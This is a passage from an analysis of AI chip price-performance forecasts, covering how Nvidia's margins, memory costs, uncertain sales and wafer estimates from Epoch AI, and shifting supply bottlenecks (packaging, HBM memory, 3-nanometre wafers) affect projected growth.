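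Performance per unit of area affects the forecast most, followed closely by margin and production cost. The gap would widen in a longer forecast because growth in performance compounds, while a change in margin happens once. The share of custom chips matters least, and it would not matter at all if Nvidia's margin fell to 60 per cent, since everyone would then pay the same markup.

Under the middle scenario's other assumptions, Nvidia's margin would have to fall from 80 to about 63 per cent by 2030 to keep price-performance growing by 49 per cent a year. A fall of that size is possible. Keeping up that pace until 2035 would require a margin of about 38 per cent, even if buyers gave up custom chips once these became the more expensive option. By 2040, Nvidia would have to sell its chips for roughly what they cost to make. Lower margins could therefore sustain this growth for some time, but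 in the long run it needs faster technical progress or falling production costs.

All these prices are for the chip alone, and they count the GB300's 4-bit speed in full. For a developer who uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, the starting price is closer to $17,000 per H100-equivalent, and every price in the two tables is about 50 per cent higher.

### Secret data

Chip makers don't publish most of the numbers that this method needs. Epoch AI estimates how many chips companies sell from their revenue, assumed prices and a guess at the mix of models. If Nvidia earns $40 billion from a chip, a price of $40,000 implies 1 million sales, while $32,000 implies 1.25 million. If the assumed price is too low, the sales estimate will be too high, and vice versa, so neither figure can be used to check the other.

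Epoch AI's *Changelog* reports that a programming error had made Nvidia's prices for 2024 and 2025 too high in the model. Correcting the error raised the estimate of H100 and H200 sales above what Nvidia had apparently disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, and its estimate of total sales ended up almost unchanged. Checking against Nvidia's disclosures was sensible, but it means that the prices are partly chosen to fit the sales.

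Estimates of area have the same problem. Epoch AI estimates the number of wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by an assumed wafer price, which could be from $17,000 to $22,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer. SemiAnalysis's counts of 3-nanometre wafers are somewhat lower than Epoch AI's in every quarter of 2025. The share of silicon that works is also secret. Epoch AI assumes 40 to 70 per cent for the B200, so a wafer could yield from 26 to 45 large working pieces.

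### Linked inputs and shifting bottlenecks

The projection varies its inputs independently, but in practice they affect one another. A GB300 has 144 gigabytes of memory for each large piece of silicon, compared with 80 in an H100. If each piece needs 1.8 times as much memory, doubling memory output provides enough for only 11 per cent more pieces. Dean's factor of 1.2 allows for memory being harder to make, but the forecast doesn't separately account for chips that need more of it.

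Memory also affects production cost the most. Epoch AI estimates that it made up 63 per cent of spending on AI chip components in late 2025, up from 52 per cent at the start of 2024, while the silicon that does the calculations made up only 13 per cent. A 20 per cent rise in memory prices would therefore raise production cost by almost 13 per cent, while the same rise in wafer prices would raise it by less than 3 per cent. A forecast based only on silicon area can miss the main reason for a change in cost.

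High prices also encourage investment in new factories, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. If those lines open, the shortage that supported high margins will ease. A forecaster who predicts both rapid growth in supply and rising margins needs to explain why demand would grow even faster than supply.

The scarcest input can change within a year. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used 98 or 99 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in late 2024 and early 2025, but only 83 to 86 per cent later in 2025. By then memory had become the main limit, so a forecast based only on packaging would have been based on the wrong bottleneck. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

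Advanced wafers may be the next limit on supply. AI chip makers use 10 per cent of production and can still outbid phone and computer makers for more. If the number of wafers they use grows 1.65-fold a year from its 2025 level and total production grows by 15 per cent a year, Dean's figure for new capacity, their share will reach about 21 per cent in 2027 and 61 per cent in 2030. Supply will probably tighten sooner for 3-nanometre wafers, which Rubin uses and which made up about two fifths of advanced production in late 2025. Apple probably uses more of them than the four AI chip designers combined.

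Dean expected wafer limits to slow growth in AI chip area from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. With performance still improving 1.35-fold a year, the computing power produced would grow 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold. Whether the price kept falling at the same rate would depend on demand. If buyers' budgets kept growing by 65 per cent a year while chip area grew by only 25 per cent, buyers would pay 32 per cent more per unit of area each year, which would cancel nearly all of the improvement in the chips.
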